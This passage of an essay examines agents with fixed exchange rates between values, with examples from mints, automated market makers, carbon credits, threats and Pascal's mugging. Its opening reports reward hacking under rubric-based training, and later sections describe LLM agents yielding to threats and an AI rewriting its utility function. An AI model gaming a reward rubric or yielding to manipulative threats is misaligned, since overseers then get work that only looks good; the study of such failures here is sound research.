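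Yang and colleagues' remedy also suggests that the average exchange rates are not the main problem. They ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step, so each criterion kept the same average share of the reward, but the same trick no longer earned reward every time. In the science experiment, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%.

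Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest handling omitted values by forbidding the robot to change anything its objective doesn't mention. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the robot would need some way to leave alone the many things that nobody has listed. They also suggest giving the robot only the attributes the person currently cares about most, letting it make a small change, and then choosing the attributes again. This guarantees an improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move faster than the person can react. The exchange rates can be fixed within each step because each step is small.

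*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for limiting optimization pressure in advance, since nobody can predict where it will start to do harm. Developers can sometimes see the turning point during training, however. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a model's answers would still change if it could read the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the stopping point based on this measure was within 100 training steps of the peak score from a panel of stronger judges. But the panel used the same rubric, so the model's answers could have started getting worse before that peak in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

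## Whether others can exploit an agent with fixed exchange rates

The council spent everything on libraries without anyone's encouragement, but other people can learn an agent's exchange rates and act on them. Fixed rates are easy to learn because they are the same in every trade. If the rates have no cycle, nobody can run a money pump on the agent, but it can still end up with less than it might have had. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on whose standards we use to measure the loss.

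### A trader who swaps one for one

Vera holds 100 units of A and 100 units of B. She values a unit of each equally, however much she has of either, and she announces that she will trade them one for one in any amount. Then the price of A elsewhere rises to 1.1 B. People give her 100 B for all her A and sell it for 110 B.

| | Vera's holdings | Worth at her own rate | Worth at outside prices, in B |
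|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 A and 100 B | 200 | 210 |
| After people take her A | 200 B | 200 | 200 |
| If she had sold the A herself | 210 B | 210 | 210 |

At her own rate, Vera has lost nothing since the start. At outside prices, she has lost 10 B to the people who took her A. But the last row shows that if she had known about the market, she would have sold her A there for 110 B and would now be 10 B better off, even at her own rate. Her values are the same in both cases, so her mistake was to post a price, which is a promise to trade at a certain rate whatever happens elsewhere.

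An agent with a fixed exchange rate between values wouldn't mind making certain trades, but it doesn't have to make them with anyone who asks. Someone who would be just as happy with €300,000 as with her house doesn't advertise it for €300,000 if similar houses sell for €400,000. If Vera knew about the market and still swapped one for one, she would be making a dominated choice, since 210 B is more than 200 B. So coherence gives her a reason to withdraw her offer.

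Vera may not find out about a change in the market in time. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, point out that a customer may accept a dealer's price because he knows something the dealer doesn't. Dealers cover their losses to such customers with the gap between their buying and selling prices, which everyone else pays too. If Vera had asked for 1.1 units of whichever good people offered for each unit she gave, nobody could have profited from the change in the market.

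### Gold and silver

Governments that coined both gold and silver had to set a rate between them. Chest of Books' *Gresham's Law* gives the usual account of what happened in the United States. In 1792 the law set the rate at 15 ounces of silver to one of gold, when the market rate was about 15½. People stopped bringing gold to the mint, and silver became the only metal coin in circulation. In 1834 Congress raised the rate to 16, which overvalued gold, and people melted down or exported the silver coins.

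The economist George Selgin says in *Gresham's Law* that no mint ever offered, as Vera would, to hand out gold for silver until it had none left. The mint coined the metal people brought, and the law made creditors accept either kind of coin at its face value. Someone who owed an ounce of gold in 1800 could sell the gold for 15½ ounces of silver, pay the debt with 15 and keep the other half ounce. The mint lost nothing, but the creditor was worse off unless he had expected payment in silver and charged more.

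Where people could ignore the official rate, both kinds of money stayed in use. After the federal government issued paper dollars in the 1860s, California's authorities refused to enforce the law requiring people to accept them at face value, and Californians used them at a discount alongside gold. Selgin adds that even an enforced rate rarely removed silver from circulation completely, because gold coins were too valuable for small change.

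The coins disappeared because of a legal price. No one had to believe that an ounce of gold was worth 15 ounces of silver, and the people who melted their coins evidently didn't believe it.

### Markets that run on a formula

An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of two assets, usually cryptocurrencies, and trades with anyone according to a formula. The simplest kind swaps one for one, as Vera did. *Dynamic Curves for Decentralized Autonomous Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Krishnamachari, Feng and Grippo, 2021) simulated such a pool with 1,000 tokens each of X and Y, while the market price of X rose steadily from 0 to 10 Y. A trader looking for price differences sold X to the pool while X was worth less than 1 Y, until the pool had no Y left. When the price rose above 1 Y, he bought all the pool's X.

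The pool had lost nothing at its own price, but at the final market prices its holdings were worth less than a fifth as much as its original tokens. The researchers then ran a second pool that copied the market price as it moved. That pool always kept more than 85% of its original stock of each token, and its value hardly changed. It too traded any amount at a single rate at any given moment, so the first pool's losses came from its outdated price.

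In *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) measure this kind of loss by comparing a pool with an investor who makes the same trades at market prices. The investor would have got 110 B for the A that Vera sold. Vera got 100 B, so she lost 10 B.

A pool can also lose this way if its rates vary with quantity. One common formula keeps the product of the two stocks constant, so each unit of A that people buy makes the next one more expensive. If Vera had used it, people would have bought about 4.65 A for 4.88 B and then stopped, because her price would have reached the market price of 1.1. She could have sold the same A on the market for 5.12 B, so she would have lost 0.24 B instead of 10 B. She loses about forty times as much with a fixed price because her whole stock is on offer at the old rate.

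Sometimes the loss is worth accepting. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that in a market where people bet on future events, we can see the loss as a subsidy to informed traders for correcting the price.

*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (2025), by the US Federal Reserve economists Du, Sonawane and Watsky, describes how a real one-for-one pool got into trouble in March 2023. Dai and USDC are stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to stay worth a dollar. MakerDAO, the organisation behind Dai, ran a program that gave one Dai for each USDC it received, up to 950 million a day. Then the company behind USDC announced that $3.3 billion of its reserves was stuck in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell as low as 86 cents, and Dai's price fell with it. USDC holders used the program up to its daily limit two days in a row.

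MakerDAO's members took just over two hours to approve a lower limit and a 1% fee. They had changed their minds about USDC by Saturday morning, but their own rules delayed any change by 48 hours, so their program kept trading at the old price until Monday. By then the government had rescued the bank's depositors and the crisis was mostly over. Much of the harm fell on people who had not offered to trade at a fixed price, including those who sold Dai that weekend. Two smaller stablecoins, which MakerDAO also swapped one for one, fell to about 91 and 96 cents.

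### Paying for something people can fake

Someone might also take advantage of an agent by lowering the price of something it values. If a builder halves the price of libraries, a council with fixed exchange rates between its values may spend all its money on libraries. The council has gained by its own standards. If the residents also wanted parks, they may be worse off, but the fault then lies with the council's objective.

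Counterfeits are different, because the agent gives up something it values for something it may not value at all. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns HFC-23, a waste gas from the production of a refrigerant. Under a United Nations scheme, factories in countries such as China and India earned credits for preventing greenhouse gas emissions, and governments and companies bought the credits to meet their climate targets. A ton of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so destroying a ton earned 11,700 credits. According to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*, destroying the gas was about five times as profitable as selling the refrigerant.

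Scientific American reported in *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters* that monitoring groups had accused a few of the 19 plants in the scheme of making extra HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. The firms denied this. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) later estimated in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* that 68% of the HFC-23 credits represented real reductions, the highest share for any type of project they studied. The share for all the projects together was below 16%.

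The scheme's flaw was that it paid for gas destroyed, even when a factory had made the gas in order to destroy it and the gas would otherwise never have been in the air. The rate of 11,700 didn't cause this problem, since it reflects the harm a ton does in the air.

Any agent that pays more for a fake than the fake costs to make will attract fakes, whether or not its rates are fixed, but a fixed rate doesn't limit how many. Suppose an agent pays 10 per unit and a fake costs 4 to make. At a fixed rate, the fakers carry on until the agent runs out of money. If it instead pays 10/√n for the nth unit, they stop after six, because the seventh brings only 3.8. An honest producer whose units also cost 4 would stop at the same point.

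A company that bought HFC-23 credits only to meet a target lost nothing if the reductions weren't real, because the credits still counted toward the target. The loss fell on people who wanted less warming. An art collector who buys a forgery, by contrast, loses by her own standards, because she wanted a genuine painting.

### Threats

An agent's exchange rates also reveal how much it would pay to prevent a loss. If Robert, the hospital administrator, will spend up to $500,000 to save a life, someone who can credibly threaten a patient can demand nearly that much. Someone who can threaten ten patients can demand ten times as much, as long as Robert has the money. Other patients then go without the treatment that money would have bought.

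But anyone who cares about something that others can damage is open to threats, whether or not their exchange rates are fixed. Ines values an hour at €70 when she is well and €20 when she is ill, and someone who could take an hour from her could still demand up to €70 on a day when she is well.

An agent can refuse to give in to threats without changing what it values, and people who expect it to refuse have less reason to threaten it. Someone who doesn't expect a refusal may still make a threat and carry it out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, test a defence that makes this less harmful. Suppose an AI agent runs Bob's business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can give the agent a surrogate goal by telling it to mind Alice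 burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds the advertisements, although Bob himself doesn't care whether she burns it. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she burns it, even though the agent has failed at something it cares about.

Alice has to believe that the agent really has this goal. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since the agent treats both threats alike. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

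Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models, using 101 stories about threats. Just explaining the goal to the model worked much less well than training it further or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model decides whether a story contains a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.

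The models could also be exploited by someone who didn't know their values. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions not to give in to pointless ones. One pointless threat in the study was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The surrogate goal also has to apply only to threats. When someone threatens Bob's agent, he wants it to treat burning money and hostile advertisements alike. If it applied the same exchange rate everywhere, it might spend his money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Because a fixed rate would make the agent worse at serving him, the defence needs a rate that depends on context.

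### Pascal's mugging

A large enough threat can work even on an agent that barely believes it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines an AI that wants only paperclips. A stranger says he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives him a tiny amount of resources. If enough paperclips are at stake, the AI should comply even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he means it. The paper suggests that the AI might change its utility function to make itself immune to such threats. Because this AI has only one value, exchange rates between values can't be what makes it vulnerable.

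Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. In Nick Bostrom's version (*Pascal's mugging*, 2009), the mugger offers a reward instead of making a threat. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days by magic. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion, and that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so the offer is worth 100 happy days to him. He hands over the wallet for an expected profit of 99 happy days.

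Pascal gives every happy day the same value, but diminishing returns would not necessarily protect him, because the mugger can promise more days. Suppose Pascal has 10,000 happy days ahead of him and scores a life by the square root of its happy days. Losing one day then lowers his score by 0.005 points. The promised days would add about a billion points, but at one chance in 10 quadrillion they are worth only 0.0000001 points, so he keeps his wallet. If the mugger instead promises 10²⁸ days and Pascal gives that promise the same probability, the offer is worth 0.01 points and he should pay.

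So diminishing returns only mean that the promise has to be larger. Pascal is vulnerable because his score has no upper limit. If no life could score more than 1,000 points, no promise at those odds would be worth a day. A fixed value per happy day rules out such a limit if the number of days is unlimited. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes the drawback of imposing a limit, which is that the value of an additional happy life then has to depend on how many others there are.

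Pascal could also trust larger promises less. He does this with money earlier in the story, when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. If his probability that the mugger would deliver fell as fast as the promise grew, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. In the original *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) doubts that this would protect an AI that bases its probabilities on how simply it can describe a possibility. A few symbols are enough to write a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

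In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Vipul Razdan proposes that AI agents ignore any probability smaller than the chance that their own reasoning is broken, which might be one in 10 billion. This cutoff would stop Bostrom's mugger. But ignored risks can add up, as they would for Mira over ten thousand evenings out. Razdan answers that most real catastrophes are far more likely than the cutoff.

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three troubling implications. It can tell us to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something enormous, as Pascal does. It can let us turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. An agent that accepts the third implication may have cyclic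 preferences, which would again expose it to a money pump.

An agent could keep its fixed exchange rates but stop maximizing expected value. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney (2018) considers a rule on which we must choose one option over another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney argues that if we are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, this rule agrees with expected value in most ordinary decisions. The rule doesn't require us to accept offers that depend on sufficiently tiny chances, so Pascal could follow it and value every happy day equally without having to hand over his wallet.

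Pascal will almost certainly lose the 10 livres, but by his own standards he made a good bet. That defence is much weaker for an AI system that manages other people's money, because its owners would almost certainly lose what it paid and may never have wanted it to value tiny chances that way.
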